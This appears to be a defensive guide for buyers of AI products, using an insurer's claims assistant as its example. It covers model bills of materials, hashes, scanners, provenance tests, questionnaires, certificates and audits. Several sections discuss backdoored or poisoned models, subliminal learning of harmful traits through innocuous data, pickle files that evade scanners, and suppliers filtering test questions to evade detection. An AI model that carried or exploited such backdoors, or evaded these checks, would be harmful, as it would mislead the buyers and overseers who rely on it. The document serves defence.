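Thirteen of the fields are about models. The producer field accepts several names, so it can list both the company that trained the original model and the one that fine-tuned it. Lineage, the earlier model that this one was fine-tuned or distilled from (trained on its output), goes in the model description with capabilities and known limitations. Because it has no field of its own, a hurried author could easily leave it out. The hash field holds a fingerprint of the weights or model file, and a second field names the method that produced it. For training, the guidance suggests a link to documentation about the methods used, so a supplier could fill in the field with a link to a vague web page.

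Here is how part of an entry for the claims assistant might look, with invented values:

| Field | Supplier's entry | Can the insurer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | ClaimsReader 3.2 | No. It sees only the label the supplier displays |
| Producers | The supplier (fine-tuning) and the upstream developer (original training) | Partly, with a lineage test |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from version 2 of the developer's open-weight model | Partly, with a lineage test |
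| Hash of the base model | A SHA-256 value | Yes, by downloading the published file |
| Hash of the fine-tuned model | A SHA-256 value | No. The supplier keeps the file |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning | No |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 closed claims and 10,000 summaries written by a model | No |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | There is nothing to verify |
| Base model's licence | Apache 2.0 | Yes, on the download page |

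The insurer can fully confirm two of the nine entries, and both describe the base model, not the model its claims staff use. The other entries depend on the supplier's knowledge and honesty, as questionnaire answers do. The list still covers more than a questionnaire would, because the insurer doesn't have to think of every question itself.

The working group tells authors to write "unknown" when they cannot supply a value, for example when they have no access to the file and so cannot calculate its hash. This is better than an invented value and gives the buyer something to follow up, but it also lets a supplier fill in every field while providing very little information. The guidance is voluntary, and the working group accepts that a list is "not sufficient" by itself and that buyers must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That works for the ordinary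 software in the product, but there is much less to connect the weights to because they have no register like CVE.

Still, a buyer should ask for the software part. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to all software, including AI. The US cyber security agency published it in July with partners from other countries. It adds hashes and the author's signature to the expected minimum, and says authors should mark unknown information explicitly. If the claims assistant used LiteLLM, a list that met this standard should name it, and the insurer would have known in March 2026 that it needed to call its supplier. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber security agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 list to bring the same benefit of quicker reactions.

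### Why suppliers and buyers are waiting for each other

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson explain why these lists are still at an early stage. Suppliers have no agreed minimum, so a company that invests now may collect the wrong information. Without a standard, buyers struggle to ask for anything meaningful, and each request they devise themselves takes up both sides' time. Toolmakers see little demand and have no settled specification, so they don't know what to build. Friedman and Leiserson don't count how many suppliers produce lists, but they know of at least two open-source projects and several companies that offer to create them, and of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally.

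They do not think the G7 guidance fills the gap. The original 2021 list of minimum elements for ordinary software set a baseline agreed through an open process, whereas the G7 fields are optional, and some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. Friedman made a similar complaint when the guidance came out, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many of the clusters were hard to measure or even define. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials until July 2025 and clearly wants the idea to succeed, which makes this account of the obstacles more believable.

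A better standard would help least with trade secrecy. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as secret, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record the gaps as "known unknowns". They hope that visible gaps and pressure from customers will gradually change what developers disclose. That may happen when the customer is a government, but an insurer paying $400,000 a year is very unlikely to change an upstream developer's policy.

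A buyer can start with less than a full list. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory and use it to answer specific questions, such as whether anything in the product is derived from a named model. This needs no common format and protects the supplier's secrets. They concede that the buyer must trust the supplier that the inventory exists and is good enough. The insurer could test this with little effort by asking about two or three randomly chosen models and timing the answers. If a supplier takes three weeks to say whether its product contains Kimi K2.5, for example, it probably has no inventory.

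If suppliers' lists are machine-readable, a buyer with 300 suppliers can search all of them at once. The two usual file formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and both have added fields for models and datasets. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats with their own scheme of 41 security fields. SPDX 3.0 matched well on a model's identity and test results. CycloneDX 1.6 had little beyond basic identity, but it did have a field for the hash of each file, which the researchers could not find in SPDX. Neither format had a standard field for backdoor search results. The comparison dates from October 2025 and both formats are still developing, so for most buyers the choice between them matters less than whether the supplier has filled in the lineage and hash.

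### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. With SHA-256, the usual choice, changing one byte of a model file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. To sign a file, the developer uses its hash and a private key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

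A valid signature shows that nobody without the signing key altered the file on a download site or in transit. But the file may already have been unsafe when its maker signed it, as with SolarWinds and LiteLLM. For example, a developer could unknowingly sign an unsafe model because someone had slipped harmful examples into its training data months earlier.

Hashes also can't link a modified model to the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as does quantisation, which rounds them to save memory. The new file's hash then looks unrelated to the old one's, because hashes can show that two files are identical but not how similar they are. The insurer could have correct hashes for both the base model and the claims assistant without having any evidence that one came from the other.

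*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of signed records to close this gap. Each dataset, each piece of training code, the resulting weights, the configuration and the program that runs the model would have its own signed hash, and each record would point back to the ones it came from. A buyer could follow the chain from the system in use back to the training data, and the check would fail if anyone had swapped the weights along the way.

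Safronov and colleagues compared their scheme, TAIBOM, with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards (the descriptive pages that developers publish with their models). They considered four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering, and finding which models a newly discovered software flaw affects. They rated TAIBOM best on all four, but they were assessing their own scheme by comparing features, and they did not measure how often it detects problems. The comparison also overstates TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoned data. Matching hashes show that a dataset has not changed since someone signed it, so they cannot reveal data that was poisoned before signing.

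Safronov and colleagues accept that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure, and that the chain depends on honest data providers and signers. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw a signature when a component turns out to be bad. Signing all of a very large dataset may be impractical, so they suggest signing samples instead. If a developer hashed a random 1% of the data blocks, a change to a single block would go undetected 99% of the time. For the insurer, the biggest problem is that the upstream developer would have to take part. If only the supplier took part, the chain would begin with a file from a download page.

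### What file scans catch

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, receives security findings from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI's database held 4 million scans covering 1.4 million model repositories. A scan searches a file for suspicious instructions without running it, and is worth running on every model because it costs almost nothing.

A clean scan does not rule out malicious code or a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which carefully written pickle files got past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. The word "backdoor" can also mislead a buyer, because in Protect AI's database it means a hidden change to the model's structure. The kind the insurer fears most, an odd phrase that makes the claims assistant recommend payment, would be in the ordinary weights, so a scan that finds no backdoor gives no information about it.

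Warnings about a model are also often missing from its derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of models that Protect AI had flagged, and used labels on Hugging Face to find fine-tuned derivatives. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 had flags of their own. The other 376 could still be unsafe. Of the 24 derivatives of the flagged sentiment-analysis model, for example, most had not been scanned and only four had moved to a safer file format. Flagged models also appeared in the code behind 185 software packages, mostly container images, and in 1,239 applications on Hugging Face.

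Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs loaded a smaller group of 289 flagged models. They found 554 places where a program loaded a model in a potentially unsafe way, and in 553 of them the loading method could trigger the weakness that got the model flagged. In 261 places the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard, and in another 272 the loading function didn't have one.

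Some of these counts overstate the danger. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was a tiny test file from Hugging Face. Other counts are probably too low, because a search for exact names misses renamed copies, and the lineage labels depend on whoever uploaded the model. If a supplier fine-tunes a flagged model and omits the label, both the study and a buyer's search would miss the new model.

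Based on the study, the insurer could usefully ask its supplier whether the program accepts only one exact version of the base model and checks the hash before loading it. Programmers have tools that do this for ordinary software packages, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent that ties a model's name to a verified hash. Hugging Face recommends fixing the version but leaves this to the developer.

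Nathanson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tried to automate such checks. They first wrote a very detailed AI bill of materials and tested it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models and their laboratory's own AI platform. Many of the questions required information that the developer had not published or that nobody could verify, and answering them by hand took too much work. They concluded that a list of components could not show how those components might combine to create a weakness, so they built a system called AIRS, which runs tests and records the results as evidence.

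The team tried AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AIRS's loading rules blocked a file in an unsafe format, and its hash check rejected a file in which the team had changed a single byte. The intact file passed. The results are clear, but they come from only three files, and the team planted the problems itself.

AIRS was much worse at finding out what the model had learned. One test looked for contamination, meaning text that should not have been in the training data, by measuring the probability the model assigned to each passage, which is usually higher for text it has seen before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.646 on the contaminated sample and 0.512 on a control. When the team allowed 5% false alarms, the test flagged half of the contaminated cases. But it also flagged 27% in the control, where a useless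 test should flag about 5%, so the sample of 30 was evidently too small to rely on. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such results only to decide what to examine next. The insurer could run AIRS on the base model, but only the supplier could run it on the claims assistant.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Suppose the supplier lets the insurer read everything it used for fine-tuning, including the 10,000 model-written summaries. The insurer's staff check them all and find them accurate and polite. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues published a result they called subliminal learning, which makes such a review less reassuring.

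*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. They started with a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher continued sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982", and the researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on the results. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, even though nothing in the numbers referred to cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Cloud and colleagues also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even after filtering the teacher's output for suspicious numbers.

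In these experiments the trait generally passed only between models that had started from the same base. This limits the danger, but a supplier could easily use two such models. The insurer's supplier might train a copy of the base model to write summaries, then use the best ones to train the product. If the copy had learned to favour one repair company, the product might learn the same preference from summaries that never mention repairs.

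It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. If that is right, a supplier could avoid the problem by fine-tuning all the weights, but this costs more, and LoRA is popular because it is cheap. A buyer also can't always find out which method was used. OpenAI does not publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, so a supplier that relies on it may be unable to tell the buyer.

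A record of where the data came from might reveal this hazard, but an accurate description of what the data contains would not. The G7 list can include such a record, since its lineage entry can name models used for distillation and its dataset fields cover how the producer made any synthetic data. The insurer should ask which model wrote each synthetic dataset, whether it shared a base model with the product, and what instructions or earlier training it had received. The phrase "summaries written by a model" in the sample entry above gives none of these details.

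### When the supplier does not name the model

All of these records depend on the supplier naming the base model, which Cursor did not do when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. Both Cursor and Moonshot later confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor's access to Kimi was part of an authorised commercial partnership, so a check for licence violations would have found nothing wrong. Reports disagree about who discovered the base model's identity. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees, while Çelebi's *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (2026) credits a user of X.

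A Cursor employee pointed out that Cursor had done most of the training itself, and that Composer 2 therefore scored differently from Kimi on standard tests. A buyer could not, then, rely only on someone else's tests of Kimi. But the base model still matters, because later training may not remove a backdoor in it. Knowing the base can also remain useful after an update, since the next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

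The discovery depended on an identifier that Cursor had left in its network traffic. Researchers are developing statistical tests that work without such an identifier, because a fine-tuned model tends to keep some of its parent's behaviour. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test the insurer could use. The tester needs detailed access to the suspected parent, including the probability it gives to each possible next word, to construct a fingerprint. The tester needs only ordinary text answers from the product. The insurer could download the open-weight base model and send the test questions to the claims assistant. At 17 cents a request, 1,000 questions would cost $170.

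*Stemma* assumes that the supplier has not adapted its product to detect the test questions or alter the answers. This is reasonable if the supplier merely forgot to mention its base model or hoped nobody would ask. But a supplier determined to deceive might filter the questions out. The questions would also be harder to put to a claims assistant that accepts only claim documents.

If the supplier names no base model, the insurer has many candidates to compare. Testing 40 of them separately, with a 5% chance of a false match each time, would produce about two false matches on average. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests the candidates as a group. It checks whether any candidate resembles the product significantly more than expected, moves that candidate to a list of probable relatives, and repeats the check on the rest until none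 stands out. With enough data, the final list includes all the true relatives at a confidence level the tester chooses in advance. The list can only include models the tester compared, so a secret or unreleased parent would not appear.

Upstream developers can also use the order of their training data to test for copies of their models. A model retains stronger traces of the examples it saw late in training than of those it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a product's behaviour correlates with the order of the examples in a particular training run. An unrelated model should show no such correlation. The tester has to know the order, which normally only the developer does, so Moonshot could use this method to look for unacknowledged copies of Kimi but the insurer could not. Buyers can use related comparisons to check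 whether a supplier has swapped a hosted model after the sale.

A supplier may have named the right base model even if a test finds no match. Suppose the insurer is 95% sure that its supplier named the right one, and uses a test that recognises 90% of true descendants and wrongly matches 5% of unrelated models. A match would raise its confidence to 99.7%, and a failure would lower it to about 67%. After a failure, the supplier would still probably be telling the truth, and may have trained the model so heavily that the test no longer recognises it. The insurer should ask to see the training records before accusing the supplier.

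## Asking the supplier: questionnaires, certificates and outside audits

Once the insurer knows that its claims assistant contains a fine-tuned open-weight model, it can ask the supplier about that model. Most buyers begin with a standard questionnaire, because a supplier with many customers may already have written answers to it.

### The standard questionnaires

Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. It costs companies $7,000 a year, according to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, and covers 21 areas, including building security, privacy and artificial intelligence. The 2024 edition added AI as an area (Mitratech, *SIG 2024*), and the September 2025 edition added references to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Shared Assessments, *2026 SIG Workbook*,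 2025). In March 2026, Shared Assessments (2026) launched a web version, SIG EV, with the same content, to replace the old spreadsheet.

The other widely used set of questions, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), is free. It came out in June as an extension of the non-profit's older questionnaire for cloud services. Its 320 questions go with a list of 247 controls, meaning safeguards that a company should have in place. Thirteen of the controls are about model security, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). A supplier can publish its own answers in the Alliance's STAR registry for Level 1, or have an outside auditor certify it for Level 2.

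Suppliers much like the insurer's already do this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) shows that OneShield, which makes software for insurance companies, has published a self-assessment for a product whose uses include claims. OneShield answered version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, so a buyer who wants answers to the current version would have to ask for them.

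AI still takes up a small part of these questionnaires. Model security accounts for about 5% of the Alliance's controls. A rival questionnaire from ProcessUnity, which sells supplier-risk software, has eight AI controls out of 225, according to the company's *March 25 Release*. Ordinary questions about logins and staff access partly make up for this, because anyone who wants to plant a backdoor has to reach the training data or the weights. The more serious weakness is that even the AI questions are mostly about the supplier rather than the model.

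### Questions about the company and questions about the model

One of the Cloud Security Alliance's sample questions, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", is about the company. A sample control, "Implement model integrity checks", means comparing the checksums of model files at least once a year or whenever a model changes hands, according to the full wording in the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. This doesn't test the model's behaviour, so a model that invents injuries would pass as long as nobody had altered the file.

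Nine of the 13 model security controls are about files, documents and systems. They include scanning and signing model files, writing documentation, protecting the training process and assessing the risks of open-weight models. The other four are more closely related to how the model behaves. Under these, a supplier should check that its documentation matches the current model, analyse how someone might attack the model, strengthen it against those attacks, and watch for "sudden shifts or unexpected changes in predictions".

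Even for these four, an auditor mainly checks that the supplier has a process. For the last one, the auditor confirms that the supplier has chosen measures of performance, set acceptable limits and arranged alerts. The Alliance does not say what the limits should be. If the claims assistant invented an injury in one summary out of 50, its supplier could meet the control by setting the limit at that rate and monitoring it.

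The two controls on attacks are the most useful for finding backdoors. Auditors should check that the supplier has considered poisoned training data, and that its countermeasures work against the weaknesses it identified. But the model security controls never mention backdoors by name, so a supplier could truthfully report that it tests for attacks when it has only tried to trick the model with hostile documents. The guidelines are also inconsistent in places. For example, the checks on safe file formats are meant for companies that build models, but they describe the duties of companies that combine other people's models into a service.

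The list's control on logging is closer to what the insurer needs. Auditors are to confirm that records of the model's output would help detect made-up or biased answers. The insurer could also ask how many such answers the records contain.

### Turning weak questions into useful ones

A useful question about a model asks for a number, a date or a set of examples, and ties it to a particular version. Here are six weak questions with better versions for the insurer's supplier:

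| Weak question | Useful request |
|---|---|
| Do you test for backdoors? | Describe the method and name the exact version you tested. What share of deliberately planted backdoors did the method find, and how often did it raise a false alarm? Send the raw results. |
| Do you verify the integrity of your models? | Give the base model's name, version and hash. On what date did you compare that hash with the file you fine-tuned? |
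| Do you monitor for made-up answers? | How many summaries from the current version did a person check against the claim documents last quarter? How many contained something the documents did not? Send the faulty ones, without personal details. |
| Do you tell customers about changes? | List every change to the base model, fine-tuning, instructions and filters in the past 12 months, with the date you told customers about each. |
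| Do you have an incident response plan? | For the last three reports of harmful output, give the dates when you received the report, fixed the problem and told other customers. |
| Do you assess your own suppliers? | What did you ask the upstream developer about backdoors and training data? Which questions did it not answer? |

A supplier could truthfully answer yes to the first weak question after running a scanner that only looks for malicious code in the model file, or after properly testing the base model and then fine-tuning it on new data. The useful request would expose both problems.

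Someone at the supplier has to look something up to answer these requests, so a specific question might have exposed the key that LiteLLM forgot to cancel. "We haven't measured that" is also a useful answer, because the insurer then knows to measure it itself or limit what the product can do. A supplier can still lie, but it has to invent figures and records, which the insurer's own tests may contradict.

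In an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, Thiyagarajan and Somasundharam argue that the SIG and the Alliance's cloud questionnaire assess a supplier's general security but not the risk created by how a particular customer uses the product. They founded a company that sells an alternative, but their criticism applies strongly to models, because neither questionnaire can account for the consequences of a false sentence in a claim file.

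Tailored requests take both sides a lot of time, so the insurer should not send them to all 300 suppliers. It could start with the makers of the coding assistant and the claims assistant, whose models can do the most damage.

### How far buyers trust the answers

Most people who send questionnaires to suppliers do not seem to believe the answers. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* surveyed 154 professionals who manage supplier risk, and only 34% said they believed suppliers' answers. In 81% of their organisations, at least three quarters of suppliers passed the questionnaire with no exceptions, but only 14% of respondents were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. Longer questionnaires did not inspire more trust. This suggests that a questionnaire with 320 questions may not do so either, though about four fifths of the organisations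 sent 100 questions or fewer.

In the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, 4% of the 112 respondents were highly confident that suppliers' answers matched reality. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 14%, because the earlier question was about suppliers' security rather than their answers.

RiskRecon, which conducted both surveys, sells security ratings that compete with questionnaires. In 2020 it recruited many of the respondents at its own workshops. Two thirds worked in finance, and all were offered gift cards. More importantly, both surveys measured opinion, and nobody went to the suppliers to check whether the answers were true.

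A much larger survey, ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), covered 1,465 people. The Ponemon Institute carried it out for ProcessUnity, which has an interest in showing that companies need better tools. Of the respondents, 53% considered their assessments of suppliers effective, while 51% did not measure whether they were. In the past year, 90% had at least one breach or security incident caused by a third party, according to their own reports, compared with 23% in Cyentia's 2024 survey. The difference probably reflects who answered and what they counted as an incident more than a sudden decline in security.

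ProcessUnity also reports that 66% of large organisations thought their assessments were effective, against 40% of small ones, although similar shares had an incident (89% and 92%). It takes this as a sign of false confidence. But large organisations usually have more suppliers and therefore more chances for something to go wrong, so a similar incident rate may mean their assessments are helping.

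### Whether the answers go with fewer incidents

Insurance brokers can offer better evidence because they see both a company's answers about its security and its insurance claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared clients' yes-or-no answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the probability of an incident among companies that answered no by the probability among those that answered yes. A result of 1 would mean that incidents were equally likely in both groups, so the answer did not help predict them.

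The best question was whether a company uses software that enforces secure settings on its systems and restores them if someone changes them. It scored 5.58, meaning that companies that answered no were more than five times as likely to have an incident. But 96% of companies answered yes. If 5% of all companies had an incident in a year, Marsh McLennan's figures would imply a risk of about 4.2% for companies that answered yes and about 24% for those that answered no. The question is therefore useful for identifying a few careless companies, but a yes should reassure a buyer only slightly.

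Some questions were poor predictors of incidents. Marsh McLennan looked at three about multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Individually, they scored between 0.84 and 1.25, and for two of them, companies that answered yes had slightly more incidents. Companies that answered yes to all three did better, with a combined score of 1.44. How widely a company uses a safeguard seems to matter more than whether it uses it at all.

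Marsh's follow-up study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), supports this. It reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. It also reports that each 25-point rise in the share of computers running a certain type of threat-detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. A questionnaire that allowed only yes-or-no answers would miss these differences in the share of computers covered.

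These results have several limitations. Marsh McLennan analysed each control separately, so the companies that enforce secure settings may simply be better run in other ways. The score of 5.58 depends on the 4% of companies that answered no. The analysts describe the claims as historical, so some companies may have answered after their incident. These companies were also describing their own security to get insurance and could lose their cover for a false answer, so they may have been more careful than a supplier filling in a customer's form.

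*Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) found that insurers' application forms also under-represent standard safeguards, particularly in governance and incident response.

None of these studies covers AI models, and nobody appears to have compared suppliers' answers about their models with how those models later behaved. The results for ordinary security are the best available guide, but they may well be too favourable, because it is harder for a company to check whether its model has a backdoor than whether it enforces its computer settings.

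### What "none known" is worth

Suppose 1% of supplied models have a backdoor, and buyers ask the suppliers of 10,000 models whether they know of one. Of the 100 suppliers with a backdoored model, 98 answer "none known", because most of them do not know about it. Of the other 9,900, 9,801 (99%) give the same answer. The rest mention a false alarm or refuse to answer.

That gives 9,899 reassuring answers, of which 98 are about backdoored models. Hearing "none known" therefore lowers a buyer's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.99%. Making suppliers more honest would change very little, because nearly all of those 98 suppliers don't know about the backdoor. Even a supplier that gives some other answer probably has a model without a backdoor, since only two of those 101 suppliers have a backdoored one.

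A test result can be much more informative. Suppose the supplier used a method that finds 80% of planted backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it finds nothing, the estimated risk of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the method finds only 10% of planted backdoors, with the same false alarm rate, the estimate falls to about 0.95%, which is hardly better than asking. The supplier could truthfully write "tested, nothing found" in both cases, so the insurer needs to know the detection rate. Even then, the 80% would be too optimistic if real attackers hide their backdoors better than the testers did.

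### The case for standard questionnaires

Standard questionnaires are cheap to obtain. The SIG's annual fee comes to about $23 per supplier when spread across 300 suppliers. Staff time costs far more, since 63% of the organisations in ProcessUnity's survey spent over 40 staff hours on each assessment. Questionnaires also burden suppliers. Danish companies interviewed for *No Silver Bullet* (2025) said questionnaires supplement certificates, or replace them when a supplier has none, but answering many similar forms with slightly different questions used up a lot of their resources.

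Buyers cause much of this duplication. In the 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, only about 17% of organisations used a standard questionnaire unchanged, and the rest adapted one or wrote their own. The insurer would do better to accept a supplier's published answers on general security and ask its own questions only about the model.

Questionnaires also screen out careless suppliers. Marsh McLennan's results suggest that a bad answer to an ordinary security question deserves attention, and a supplier's failure to name its base model probably does too. It helps to ask before signing a contract. In the Cyentia Institute's 2024 survey, 49% of supplier-risk teams could block a new supplier over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing relationship.

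Written answers also create a record that the buyer can use later. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes a dispute in which an insurer used a customer's application against it. The customer had ticked yes to questions such as whether it would "control and track all changes to your network". According to IAPP's commentary, a tick cannot describe a company's actual procedures precisely. The SEC's case against SolarWinds also relied on a written record, the company's Security Statement. A specific answer makes a better record than a tick because it is easier to check. If the claims assistant's supplier writes that it compared the base model's hash on 3 March, that claim can be checked against its logs.

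### What certificates examine

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

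The supplier writes the description of its own system and decides which optional subjects to include. It may also leave its own suppliers' controls outside the audit, so the maker of the claims assistant could have an excellent report that covers almost nothing about the upstream developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors who receive such a report to check whether it covered risks specific to AI. The insurer should do the same and read the list of exceptions and the dates. If the supplier included processing integrity, the auditor's tests of it are worth reading, because that is the part most likely to concern the assistant's output.

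A good SOC 2 report can show that two people had to approve every change to the model during the period it covers, but not that the changes made the model safer. LiteLLM was compromised for the second time six weeks after it announced a new report.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company has to satisfy an outside body that it has AI policies, makes people responsible for them, assesses the risks and keeps reviewing all of this. Bregkou, who works for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes the standard as a set of requirements and high-level objectives that the Alliance's controls put into practice. By the Alliance's own comparison, the standard fully matches 59% of those controls and partly matches another 39%.

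The insurer could infer from such a certificate that the supplier probably has someone in charge of AI risks and a list of them. That is worth knowing, especially about a small company. But two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model invents an injury once every 10,000 requests and the other's does so once every 100.

Newer certificates are more specific to AI. AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. According to Bregkou, 104 of the Alliance's 247 controls have no equivalent in the version of AIUC-1 from the second quarter of 2026. Of these omissions, 97 are deliberate, because AIUC-1 leaves ordinary security to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The other seven include safe formats for model files and a bill of materials for the service, both of which a buyer of somebody else's model particularly needs.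 The insurer would have to ask about them separately.

HITRUST runs a security certification scheme widely used in American healthcare. The topics in its AI certificate come closest to the insurer's concerns, and include poisoned training data, poisoned models and compromised models from third parties. The list of topics doesn't include test results, so the insurer should ask how the assessor checked for a compromised model and whether this involved running the model.

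A buyer can ask any certificate holder which model version the assessor examined and what the assessor did with it. For most management certificates, the assessor will not have examined any particular version.

### What upstream developers publish

The upstream developer usually knows the most about the base model, but the insurer has to rely largely on what the developer publishes. A system card can be good evidence of harmful behaviour, because a developer can run far more tests than any buyer and has access to versions that buyers never see. The card can also include failures that a salesperson would be unlikely to mention.

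The insurer should read the card for the exact version its supplier used, and should look for tests that resemble summarising claims. If a card reports made-up facts in 1% of summaries of news articles, the same rate would produce 2,000 faulty claim summaries a month at 200,000 requests. But claim files are longer and messier than news articles, and the supplier's fine-tuning may have raised or lowered the rate, so the insurer should treat the 1% as a starting point for its own tests.

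System cards are weaker evidence about backdoors, since the developer can report only what it looked for and found. They can also be deliberately incomplete. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing risk information in system cards, but accept that a developer may responsibly omit details such as security weaknesses, particularly if auditors can see them.

Developers differ widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored large developers out of 100 for what they make public. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the criteria and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less.

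The index measures openness, and a very open developer can still have an unsafe model. The more useful finding for a buyer is that training data was among the subjects on which developers disclosed least, since it is one of the main places where an attacker could plant a backdoor.

Another source is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire for AI developers. It covers how they identify risks, including those found through incident reports and those posed by autonomous agents. Developers complete it once for everyone, so they avoid answering some questions repeatedly. Much of it is tick-boxes with follow-up questions for more detail, and the follow-up answers are the ones worth reading.

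### Outside audits of upstream developers

An outside auditor can see things that a developer will not publish, but the audit's value depends on how much access the auditor gets. An auditor with the same access as an ordinary customer can test the model's behaviour, but the insurer could do that itself. Access to the weights also lets the auditor examine the model's internals and test it without the developer's filters. With the training records, the auditor can also find out where the data came from and who could change it.

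The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for companies that build models call for a lot of this access. To check the security of training, auditors should review code in depth, examine how the company handles data, assess its computers and interview its staff. Such an audit could show, for example, that 200 people could alter the training data without leaving a trace, which would be important to know even if the auditor never found a backdoor. The audit would also help with the knowledge condition, because the developer might learn something about its own model.

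Open-weight models are easier to audit in that a group of insurers could hire someone to examine the claims assistant's base model without asking its developer. They would still need the developer's cooperation to see the training records and the supplier's cooperation to examine the fine-tuned version.

Normally the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical. Buyers could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor while the developer pays, or a regulator could choose. If the buyers pay, each has a reason to wait for the others to do so. A fee built into the model's price is therefore more practical, although the developer has to agree to it.

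Sharing an audit is much less wasteful than having each buyer assess the developer separately. If 1,000 buyers each spent 40 hours on the same developer, that would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's full-time work, and most of them would see only the published documents. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, each of the 1,000 buyers would pay $2,000, which is 0.5% of what the insurer pays for its claims assistant every year. New versions would add to the cost, but the auditor could examine the training process once a year and repeat only the tests of the model for each major release.

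Many buyers can rely on one report only if it names the exact version, describes the auditor's access and tests, gives the detection rates, and states who paid and what the developer refused to provide. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for a buyer's audit plans to include its upstream providers, and such a report would be a realistic way for the insurer to do this. However, if the auditor misses a backdoor, 1,000 buyers will all be wrong, so those with the most to lose should still run their own tests.

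Audits of the largest developers may soon become more common. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a shared standard to apply. The underlying accord, signed in September, is voluntary.

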